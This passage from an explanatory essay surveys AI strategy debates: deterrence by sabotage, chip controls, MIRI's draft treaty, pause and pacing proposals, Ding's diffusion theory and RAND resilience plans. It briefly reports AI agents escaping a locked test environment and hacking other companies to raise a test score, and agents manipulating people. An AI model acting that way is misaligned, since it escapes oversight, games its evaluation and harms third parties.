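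The two sides also give opposite advice about secrecy. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to guard AI companies like military bases. Hendrycks doubts that this is practical, because security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take many years and drive away foreign researchers the companies depend on. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* puts protection against terrorists and disloyal insiders first. Hendrycks also thinks that some openness between the superpowers would make both safer. This is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's fear that stolen secrets would erase the American lead, but a state that has given up on winning a monopoly on superintelligence has less to lose from spies.

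### Terrorists, chips and Taiwan

Deterrence works on governments because they have something to lose, but it does little against a terrorist group that wants to build a biological weapon with AI. The second part of the strategy is therefore non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from such groups. Governments would control advanced AI chips as they control uranium, by recording where every chip goes, stopping smugglers, and perhaps requiring chips to report their location. They would also protect the weights of the most capable models from theft. Companies would build in safeguards against misuse, much as firms selling synthetic DNA screen orders for known pathogens. Controlling chips makes sense because few companies can make them, and because Hendrycks and colleagues find a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its performance on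 standard tests.

Rivals could cooperate on tracking chips even while they threaten each other's largest AI projects. The United States has always had an interest in Russia knowing where its nuclear material is, and Hendrycks thinks Washington and Beijing have a similar shared interest in knowing where chips are.

The third part, competitiveness, means staying strong without seeking dominance. It calls on states to buy AI-enabled drones, set legal rules for AI agents, prepare for disruption from automation, and above all make more of their own AI chips. Western-allied countries add over 90% of the value in the supply chain for these chips, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues, but the chain ends in Taiwan. Many forecasters gave at least a 20% chance of a Chinese invasion within the decade, and if the United States lost access to Taiwan's chips, it would lose its main advantage in AI. Moving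 production home would guard against that, but it would also remove one of the weak points that, according to the strategy, China could use to restrain an American AI project.

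## The case for a negotiated halt or slowdown

Hendrycks and colleagues count on the fear of sabotage to slow everyone down. Others in the AI-risk community want governments to agree to slow or stop AI development. Their proposals range from a worldwide ban on more powerful models to a short delay that one company imposes on itself, so an objection to one often doesn't apply to another.

A halt would stop companies from training more capable models until researchers know how to control them. A slowdown would let them continue, with more time for safety work between models. Governments could arrange either by treaty, or one government could impose it at home. The worry that China would cheat is a strong objection to a treaty, but not to a domestic rule, which doesn't depend on Chinese compliance. Those who worry about America losing its lead have more reason to oppose a domestic rule than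 a treaty that also binds China.

### From a six-month pause to a worldwide ban

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify. It called on governments to impose a moratorium only if the labs didn't act quickly. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter also urged governments to make companies liable for harm from AI, pay for safety research and set up new regulators. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that labs could continue other research and keep offering products already on the market.

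The labs did not pause. Amodei later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), didn't sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. His TIME essay that month, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. They would be ready to bomb a rogue data centre, and nuclear-armed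 allies would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes got most of the attention. Airstrikes make more sense as a way to enforce a treaty, since a ban that countries can ignore without consequences restrains only those that already agree with it. But threatening to bomb a nuclear power is an extreme measure, and his case for it depends on his near-certainty that the alternative is extinction.

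He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made that case at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggested that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Two months later their colleagues published a draft treaty, and MIRI's announcement of it, *New Report*, cited the book.

### What the draft treaty requires

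In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could proceed without risking catastrophe. Meanwhile, people could keep using AI applications that are already safe.

The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Developers could freely train models using fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they would need approval and would be monitored, and above 10²⁴ they couldn't train at all. GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, probably took about twenty times the upper limit, so new models would have to be much smaller.

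Inspectors would track chips because they can't observe computations directly. Members would put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip used for many leading models since 2023, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cheat would gain little from hiding a single cluster of that size, though many small clusters working together would be a bigger problem.

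Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. If researchers learned to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a ceiling of 10²⁴ would allow what used to take 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because research doesn't require a large building. Scher acknowledged in a talk three months before the draft appeared, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a plan by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, relies more on the computing limit, which an international agency could lower to make up for better algorithms.

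Members of MIRI's proposed coalition would not sell advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stayed out. Aguirre would also use export controls against countries that stayed out, and would offer technical help to those that joined.

Enforcement in the MIRI draft begins with inspections and diplomatic pressure. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members could disrupt its project whether or not it had signed, with sabotage or force as a last resort. MAIM is similar, but each state would act on its own intelligence rather than on an agreed rule and evidence from inspectors. Abecassis compares the coalition to defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Britain's alliance with Stalin is one example.

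Scher and colleagues accepted that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the draft agreement. They thought the agreement would work technically if states adopted it at once, but that new ways of developing AI could undermine it. They also conceded that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist.

### Why a selfish state might prefer to stop

A state could want a treaty to halt or slow AI development out of self-interest alone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe, no matter who builds it. That catastrophe would harm the country that won the race as well as every other country.

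*Against racing to AGI* gives the payoffs of the race as supporters of racing see them. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a 50% chance of losing control of the AI, and that each state values this outcome at −10 no matter who built the system. The table shows one state's expected payoffs. The first number in each cell is the payoff without this risk, and the second is the payoff with it. The rival faces the same payoffs, and all the numbers are illustrative.

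| | The rival stops | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state stops** | 3 → 3 | 0 → −5 |
| **The state races** | 4 → −3 | 2 → −4 |

A state that races alone used to get 4. It now has an even chance of 4 or −10, which averages −3, so it does better to stop if its rival stops. If its rival races, racing is still slightly better, at −4 rather than −5. The game is now a trust dilemma, like Katzke and Futerman's. They assumed that a solo win was worth little, whereas here it is still the best outcome but too dangerous to attempt.

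With these payoffs, stopping can be the better choice only if the chance of catastrophe is above one in fourteen, or about 7%. The higher the chance, the less a state needs to trust its rival. At a 10% risk, a state should stop only if it is at least 82% sure its rival will too. At a 50% risk, it needs to be only about 14% sure. So someone who thinks catastrophe is likely can accept a treaty with fairly unreliable inspections, while someone who thinks it merely possible should insist on very reliable ones. Some of the disagreement about verification probably comes from different views of how dangerous AI is.

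The table also shows why MIRI's researchers want enforcement. A state that stops while its rival races still faces a 50% chance of disaster. It can protect itself only by getting the rival to stop, by agreement or by force.

This argument's weak point is that leaders act on the risk they believe in. If Beijing put the chance of losing control of AI at 50% and Washington put it at 2%, Washington would still expect to do better by racing, and Beijing would know it. *Against racing to AGI* partly avoids this problem by counting other catastrophes, such as a preventive war or a small group using obedient AI to seize power. These risks depend on different assumptions, so a leader who doubts that AI would escape control might still think a race too dangerous.

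### Slowing down without stopping

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents, without being asked, had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

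In 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools were for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and the signatories left open when to use them. OpenAI supported the statement, saying that the world might at some point need to pace AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

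In September, Amodei argued that the time had come to slow down. He said AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also worried that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet. Unlike in 2023, researchers now had models worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

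Amodei's plan has three steps, and he says that "pacing does not mean halting". First, each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

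The second step is easier than the third in one respect. A company that slows down alone risks losing business to competitors, a situation Axios described as a prisoner's dilemma. A government can end that dilemma by imposing the same rule on every company, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a domestic law that would require companies to assess the risks of new models and accept outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block training runs or releases that were too dangerous. The most novel part is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company develops a much more capable model, during which the company could not use that model to improve future frontier models. The aim is to lengthen each round of an intelligence explosion while leaving people in charge throughout.

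Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself and postponed training its next model from November to at least January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates from the group's model, all with wide uncertainty:

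- A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.
- A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks.
- Postponing one training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

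If these figures are roughly right, the waiting period would provide much less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for, unless regulators used the power his outline gives them to lengthen it considerably. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race by trying to lead it. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks a leading company can pull others towards safer practices.

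Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic rule could not be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to negotiate a slowdown. MIRI's draft is one deal he has in mind. If China proved determined to race whatever terms it was offered, he would have the United States resume development, going as slowly as it could without losing the race and trying to slow China too.

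In the November essay Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A week later, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China. Amodei and Lifland are therefore closer on a treaty than on what the United States should do before it has one. The United States might be able to use some of its lead to do the necessary safety work if that takes a year or two, but the country would need China's agreement if it takes ten. Nobody can say with much confidence how long the work will take.

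## The case that spreading AI matters more than inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that in the industrial revolutions he studied, the advantage went to the country that spread a new technology most widely through its economy, and that inventing the technology did not settle which country came out ahead. The spread took decades. People who want to race to superintelligence, sabotage it or ban it, by contrast, all treat its invention as the decisive event. If AI follows the same course as the earlier technologies, a government could reach superintelligence first and still fall behind a country that makes better use of ordinary AI.

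### Leading one industry or changing all of them

Ding disputes the "leading sectors" account, in which a new technology creates a fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, and the country that dominates the industry turns its profits into power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, who wrote that great powers had become hegemons through a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A government that believes this will pay for the best research and try to stop its rivals from copying it, much as Aschenbrenner recommends.

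Drezner has since softened his position. In a review of the book, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), he agreed that scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors and too little to general-purpose technologies.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, raises productivity across many sectors. Ding told The Wire China that such technologies can keep improving and have many uses. They also need other inventions to go with them. An electric car is an important product, but its only use is transport. Ding points out that advances in AI will change how companies make electric cars, while progress in electric cars will do little for AI.

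General-purpose technologies take a long time to deliver their full benefits because their users have to reorganise. In steam-powered factories, one big engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Ding explained in EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024) that owners at first just replaced the engine with an electric motor and gained little. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory. Ding told ChinaTalk that such advances have often taken four or five decades to have their full impact.

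No country can keep such a technology to itself for that long, because too many firms in too many places are working on it. So countries differ mainly in how well they use it, and Ding thinks this depends above all on "ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors". A new engineering discipline turns the tricks of a few experts into standard methods that an average graduate can apply in a brewery or a bank. Countries adopt the technology sooner when their schools and universities train many such people and their universities have close links with businesses.

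### Britain, the United States and Japan

Ding thinks iron machinery, which spread gradually into one British industry after another, did more to put Britain ahead in the first industrial revolution than cotton, which histories often centre on. He attributes Britain's advantage to a higher average level of technical knowledge among machinists and early mechanical engineers, who could put the new machines to work. Mechanics' institutes taught applied mechanics at evening lectures, and trade associations brought engineers together with scientists and entrepreneurs. Ding doubts that Britain led because it had inventors like James Watt, since France was producing major breakthroughs too.

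This claim is narrower than the book's title suggests. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that he was asking only how new technology, if it drove Britain's rise, made the British economy more productive than its rivals. Readers can accept his answer and still think the navy or the empire mattered more.

In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany was strongest in chemistry, and the United States sent its best chemistry students there for their doctorates. Yet the United States became the leading economy, overtaking Britain in efficiency as well as size. American manufacturers had learned to make interchangeable parts, using machine tools to cut them so precisely that any part would fit any copy of the product. The method spread to sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods. Land-grant universities taught practical mechanical engineering all over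 the country, so manufacturers could hire people who knew how to use the method. Even in chemicals, the United States benefited by applying basic processes in many industries.

The third case is Japan, a challenger that failed. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry in the 1980s, and in a poll late in the decade, more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet threat. Japan's productivity reached about 90% of the American level, then stalled in the 1990s. Ding's explanation is that American businesses adopted computers faster, especially in services, because they had more software engineers to hire. American universities set their own courses and attracted students from abroad, while Japan's education ministry tried to control the software curriculum and built up a few centres of excellence.

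Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the book's reviewers, find the Japanese case strong evidence, because the leading-sector account predicted that Japan would overtake the United States, which didn't happen. But slow computerisation is only one possible reason Japan fell short. Ding himself mentions fiscal and monetary policy, and David Kang, another reviewer, puts more weight on Japan's smaller population and its reluctance to reform. Kang calculates that Japan's economy grew by 0.97% a year from 1990 to 2019, and that at 3% a year it would have been almost twice as large by the end of that period.

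Ding replied that Japan's output had peaked at 71% of America's, and its output per person at around 85%, so its size had not ruled it out as a challenger. This answers the point about population well, but not the one about reform. Perhaps Japanese firms were slow to computerise partly because the country put off reforms, in which case Kang and Ding are describing the same failure.

Ding has only three cases, each with several plausible explanations, so he also compares a larger group of countries to see whether software engineering skills and computerisation are correlated beyond the great powers. This comparison can support his claim about skills, but it can't show that diffusion decides which great power leads, because the lead has changed so rarely.

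Wei and Solingen also object that the book doesn't specify in advance which kinds of training work, so it risks crediting whatever training the winner happened to have. Ding concedes the point, and notes that the institutions have ranged from evening lectures to computer science degrees. Drezner complains that general-purpose technologies are hard to recognise until they have changed the economy. Twenty years ago, many people expected nanotechnology to be one. For AI, Ding can point to evidence that patents citing machine-learning patents come from a wider range of fields than patents citing biotechnology patents.

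### China's diffusion deficit

Ding applied the theory to AI before the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023. In his testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he argued that China was much better at inventing technology than at spreading it. Using the Global Innovation Index, a standard ranking of countries, he separated measures of invention, such as the quality of a country's top three universities, from measures of diffusion, such as links between businesses and universities. The first two rows of the table give each country's average world rank on each set of measures, so a lower number is better.

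| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation, average rank (2020) | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion, average rank (2020) | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Access to and use of information technology, rank (2017) | 83 | 16 |
| Firms using cloud computing (2018) | Less than half the American rate | Over 85% |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference (2020–2021) | 29 | 159 |

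The United States ranks 15 places lower in the second row than in the first, so it has a diffusion deficit too. China's drop is more than twice as large.

Ding compares China with the Soviet Union, which spent heavily on research, trained large numbers of scientists and launched Sputnik. Americans who judged it by its doctorates and research budgets were alarmed. But new ideas spread slowly through its planned economy, as the CIA noticed in 1969, and the Soviet Union never adopted computers as widely as the United States did.

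He told the senators to "keep calm" and not to let fear of China stop them from regulating AI. He also recommended paying for community colleges to train AI workers and for advisers to help small businesses adopt AI. He suggested to ChinaTalk that smaller universities and firms be given access to computing power. Later, replying to Drezner and colleagues, he called turning away Chinese students self-destructive, since they add to America's supply of AI engineers. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, worries about the knowledge such people might take back to China.

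The figures in the table are now old, and several analysts who agree with Ding that diffusion matters think China is winning at it. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that new Chinese models score within a few percent of the best American ones at about a tenth of the price, and that Chinese companies are using "good enough" AI at scale. China now leads the world in installing industrial robots, which Ding listed in 2023 among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt.

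Ding could reply that Japan, too, had superb factories and a backward service sector. The comparison would hold if China kept using AI mostly in manufacturing, but weaken if its hospitals and offices adopted AI as readily. Until someone measures AI use across both countries' whole economies in the same way, the theory can support both Ding's view that Washington can relax a little and the other analysts' view that it should hurry.

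### Several races instead of one

In September 2025, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Lauren Kahn used the argument about diffusion to criticise the race to superintelligence. In their Foreign Affairs article, *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, they pointed out that researchers can't agree on what AGI is, which makes it a poor goal for a race. They also doubted that the first country to reach it could lock out the rest. The German engineer Nicholas Otto invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company whose advantage was in production, not in engines.

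They want the American government to train its staff to use AI, modernise its computers and data, and spend billions of dollars on AI over the next few years, especially for the Pentagon. They draw partly on China's example. Beijing's AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread adoption in particular industries by 2027, and the Chinese government wants AI to be something like national infrastructure by 2030.

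Part of their case rested on the weaknesses of 2025's models, such as shallow reasoning and the modest improvement that GPT-5 seemed to offer. That part has aged badly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who also expect AI to spread slowly, avoided this mistake because their argument is about what happens after a model works. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who came round to their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 had probably misunderstood that view.

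RAND's paper on running the right race gives similar advice and is mostly about how the United States should run a "diffusion marathon". Even Eric Schmidt, within months of proposing MAIM, wrote with Selina Xu in the New York Times that Americans should stop obsessing over AGI, according to Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*.

Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy, and Jim Mitre of RAND keep the sprint but add four other contests. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they put the United States narrowly ahead in the first and in a weaker position in the others:

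- **Inventing the best models.** China's best are only months behind. Washington should secure power, chips and talent for its companies, enforce export controls and protect laboratories from spies.
- **Using AI in defence and intelligence.** American agencies buy slowly and get the newest models late. They should develop applications together with the AI companies.
- **Using AI in the economy.** China has factories that run day and night without workers. The United States should subsidise AI in manufacturing, logistics and energy, and retrain people who lose their jobs.
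- **Supplying the world.** American companies invest mostly in rich partner countries, which leaves much of Africa, Asia and Latin America to subsidised Chinese systems. Washington should help pay for data centres and cloud services there.
- **Avoiding a race to the bottom.** Both countries are tempted to cut corners on safety. They should share information about AI accidents while they compete over the rest.

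These aims conflict. Export controls may protect the American lead in models, but they limit what American companies can sell abroad. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) want to adjust the controls and encourage more American models that anyone can download, because China gains influence by giving its own away. A government that followed this advice could hardly treat every model as a military secret. Kahl has since argued, in *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, that neither country can achieve true dominance in AI.

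### When the technology can do the adopting

AI might be able to improve itself and reorganize a factory, which steam engines, electric motors and the computers of the 1980s could not do. An AI agent can write the software that connects a model to a company's records, draft new procedures and teach staff to follow them. If it can also do the work of an ordinary engineer, AI would supply the scarce resource in Ding's theory, and a country short of engineers could rent millions of AI ones. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility when they ask whether AI, by replacing workers, could become the main driver of its own diffusion.

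Ding considers it reasonable to argue that AI is different because it can help build better AI. But he told EIG that he still expects adoption to be messier than this argument suggests, because people will have to monitor the systems and organisations will have to adapt. He also accepted that using AI agents may depend more on communicating well than on engineering. If it does, his case that America will stay ahead would be weaker, because several of his reasons concern the training of engineers.

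How much AI could speed up its own adoption depends on how much of the delay is technical. Suppose a technology takes 40 years to spread, with 30 spent on technical work, such as designing equipment and training engineers, and ten on things people must decide or agree on, such as safety approvals, new contracts and when to replace a building. If AI does the technical work ten times faster, the whole process takes 13 years, and even if AI does it a hundred times faster, the process takes a little over ten. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how adoption could be far faster than it was for electricity and still take longer than the one to three years in which Aschenbrenner expects a decisive lead.

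Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take roughly this position. They call advanced AI transformative, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They contrast this view with "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which matters because adoption involves open-ended tasks such as reorganising a hospital.

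The human part of the delay isn't fixed either. American car makers switched to building tanks and aircraft within about a year of Pearl Harbor because the government stopped civilian production and paid for the conversion. A state that believed its survival depended on AI might likewise waive approvals and override objections. So an arms race could make AI spread faster than Ding's peacetime cases suggest, though probably with more accidents.

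Supporters of racing can also accept Ding's whole theory and reply that atomic bombs did not have to spread through the economy to change the balance of power, because a few were enough. If a superintelligence could design a decisive weapon, its owner would likewise not need to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. Ding allows for this. He told the Senate that his testimony was mainly about long-run economic competition and had less bearing on military power, where it may be right to put invention first. His theory is therefore a good reason to doubt that the inventor of superintelligence would dominate the world economy, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would gain a military advantage. The inventor would still need time to turn designs into working weapons.

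### Adoption in firms and armed forces

Horowitz and Kahn cite estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88% of pilots never reach production. They also cite a forecast by Gartner, an IT research company, that firms will scrap 40% of their AI agent projects by 2027. These figures fit Ding's view that a working model is only the first step. But they date from 2025, when agents were much weaker, and failure rates don't measure how quickly AI spreads. A company that tries a hundred uses of AI and keeps twelve has changed more than one that tries two and keeps both. Gartner's forecast also implies that most agent projects will survive.

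AI adoption is slowest in fields where mistakes can kill. *AI as Normal Technology*, the Knight First Amendment Institute paper in which Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their view, gives the example of a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already knew. Errors like this give hospitals good reason to move carefully, and they would still need to check a more capable model.

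Software is at the other extreme. Programmers can test the results immediately and don't need a licence, and AI companies now rely on AI for much of their coding and a growing share of their research. The AI-risk community can fairly argue that fast adoption matters most in software because that is the industry that improves AI. Ding's supporters can answer that software is also the easiest case, and that many other industries have far more machinery, regulation and paperwork.

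The evidence on armed forces is thinner. Kahl and Mitre describe a Pentagon that struggles to work with Silicon Valley and has a culture that resists change, and they think China's policy of merging civilian and military technology gives it an edge. These are judgments by people who know the institutions rather than measurements. Buying AI is also different from using it, and Ding told the Senate that a military that is first to field an advanced system may take much longer to spread it through all its branches.

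Ding's theory would be in doubt if companies with hardly any engineers began to adopt AI as quickly as companies with many, because their AI agents did the work of adapting it to the business. It would also fail if productivity across the American economy, which has grown by about 2% a year since the Second World War, began to grow several times faster soon after AI took over AI research, with no similar change in countries that had slightly older models and plenty of engineers.

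The economic case for racing would fail if AI did nearly all AI research, models improved many times faster, and three years later the leading country had gained little on a rival that used weaker models more widely. The military case would fail if the leader's armed forces had no important new weapons by then. A lack of growth alone would not yet show that Ding was right, since under his theory growth could take decades to appear.

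Governments have to choose policies before any of these results are known. More electricity for data centres would be useful whichever side is right, as Horowitz and Kahn say of several measures that support both adoption and more advanced AI. Merging the AI companies into a national project makes sense only if Aschenbrenner is right, while spending the same money on community colleges makes sense mainly if Ding is right.

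## The case for resilience and restraint in place of racing or sabotage

Ding's theory is more reassuring about the economy than about new weapons. Several RAND strategists have looked for a way to prepare for a rival's military gains from AI without racing, sabotage or a ban on AI. They want the United States to be able to withstand a bad surprise, including a Chinese lead.

### Promising not to attack

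Mazarr calls his scheme Resilient Equilibrium. He assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields. AI might transform some industries while adding much less to biology, where causes interact in ways that even great intelligence may not untangle. Neither the United States nor China would suddenly surpass the other at everything, so there would be no obvious moment to attack. Mazarr instead expects a growing series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist who makes a pathogen with AI's help or a model that causes harm nobody intended, and bombing Chinese data centres would do nothing about most of them.

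His plan has four parts:

- Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as bioterrorism.
- The United States watches AI progress in China and elsewhere as closely as it can, and learns to detect accidents and trace attacks.
- It keeps investing in AI, so that it never falls far enough behind to do something desperate.
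- It makes its AI industry and its society hard to knock out. It would hide, disperse and duplicate data centres, and train people to keep essential services running when computers fail.

Mazarr considers the last part the most important, because it would serve the same purpose as a secure second strike. He argues that peace held between the superpowers because neither could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM requires each side to remain able to strike first.

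So he advises states to protect their data centres, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave them exposed. *AI 2040*, a plan by AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, also favours exposure. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and create a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". The disagreement depends on whether a data centre is more like a missile submarine or a first-strike weapon under construction. Both sides are safer when nobody can destroy the submarine, but a rival will feel safer if it can destroy the unfinished weapon.

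Mazarr concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with game theory. If two states play only once, each sabotages the other, although both would do better by cooperating.

Repetition can change this. Suppose each state gets 3 points in a round when both hold back and 1 when both sabotage. A state that sabotages alone gets 4 and its victim gets 0. If one act of sabotage ends cooperation for good, the saboteur gains 1 point in the first round and loses 2 in every later one, compared with holding back. With these invented numbers, a state does at least as well by holding back if the chance of another round is one in three or higher. But if a single round could settle everything, the victim would have no later round in which to retaliate.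 Mazarr's promise therefore depends heavily on his forecast that superintelligence will come gradually. Root also finds that shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, could give rivals a reason to cooperate.

Leaders would have to believe the forecast too. Predd and colleagues report that in the RAND game about two rival AGI projects, the players who didn't believe the forecast wanted steps that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Mazarr replies that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think this way yet, and that leaders will be able to see how uneven progress is.

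Mazarr's prediction that the first serious AI "threat moments" might come within months has already come true. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026, and agents manipulated people in a similar incident at Anthropic. These were separate dangers of the kind Mazarr described, and neither gave any country power over another. But they are weak evidence that the later steps will also be gradual.

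"Restraint" also has an older meaning in American foreign policy, which is to take on fewer commitments abroad. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for that kind of restraint in the age of AI. Mazarr's version is narrower, and the United States could practise it without leaving any alliance.

### Riding out a rival's lead

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding, instead of launching missiles on a warning that could be false. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy, which is meant to prevent disaster whatever course AI takes. They think it is dangerous in itself for states to believe that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that belief drives them into an all-out race.

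The strategy mainly calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve little, and to develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Neither measure slows AI development or aims to win the race, so American companies could carry on as they are.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blogger's review, describes two agencies that Frelinger and Mueller would set up. A Strategic AI Response Agency would speed up countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous foreign uses of the technology.

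In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller had already described a third way to prevent an attack, besides denial and punishment: a state can make the status quo more attractive to its rival, for example by sharing technology or letting the rival see what the state is doing. Mazarr relies on this kind of reassurance as well as on denial. AGI Rideout relies mostly on denial, so its strategy doesn't depend on any promise from China and works even against a hacker nobody can identify.

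Hardening data centres could still alarm China. The reviewer points out that Beijing might see this as preparation for a bid for dominance, which would be a typical security dilemma. Better protection would make an American project safer to run whatever its purpose, and Beijing would have few ways to tell a cautious project from a reckless one.

The reviewer also finds a contradiction in the intelligence plan. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that spies can tell when a rival is close to AGI, but they count on spies to notice dangerous applications early. The second task does look easier, at least for physical weapons. A new missile has to leave the laboratory, go through tests and reach the troops, and spies can look for signs of each step, whereas a cyberweapon can stay hidden until someone uses it.

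According to the reviewer, Frelinger and Mueller call their strategy relatively cheap, but the reviewer doubts that it is. Dispersing computers, adding spare power supplies and guarding staff all take money and engineers from AI development. Jackson's RAND paper partly answers this objection by treating resilience as a competitive advantage. If AI accidents become common and serious, a country that copes with them well may do better in every part of the competition, even if others build better models.

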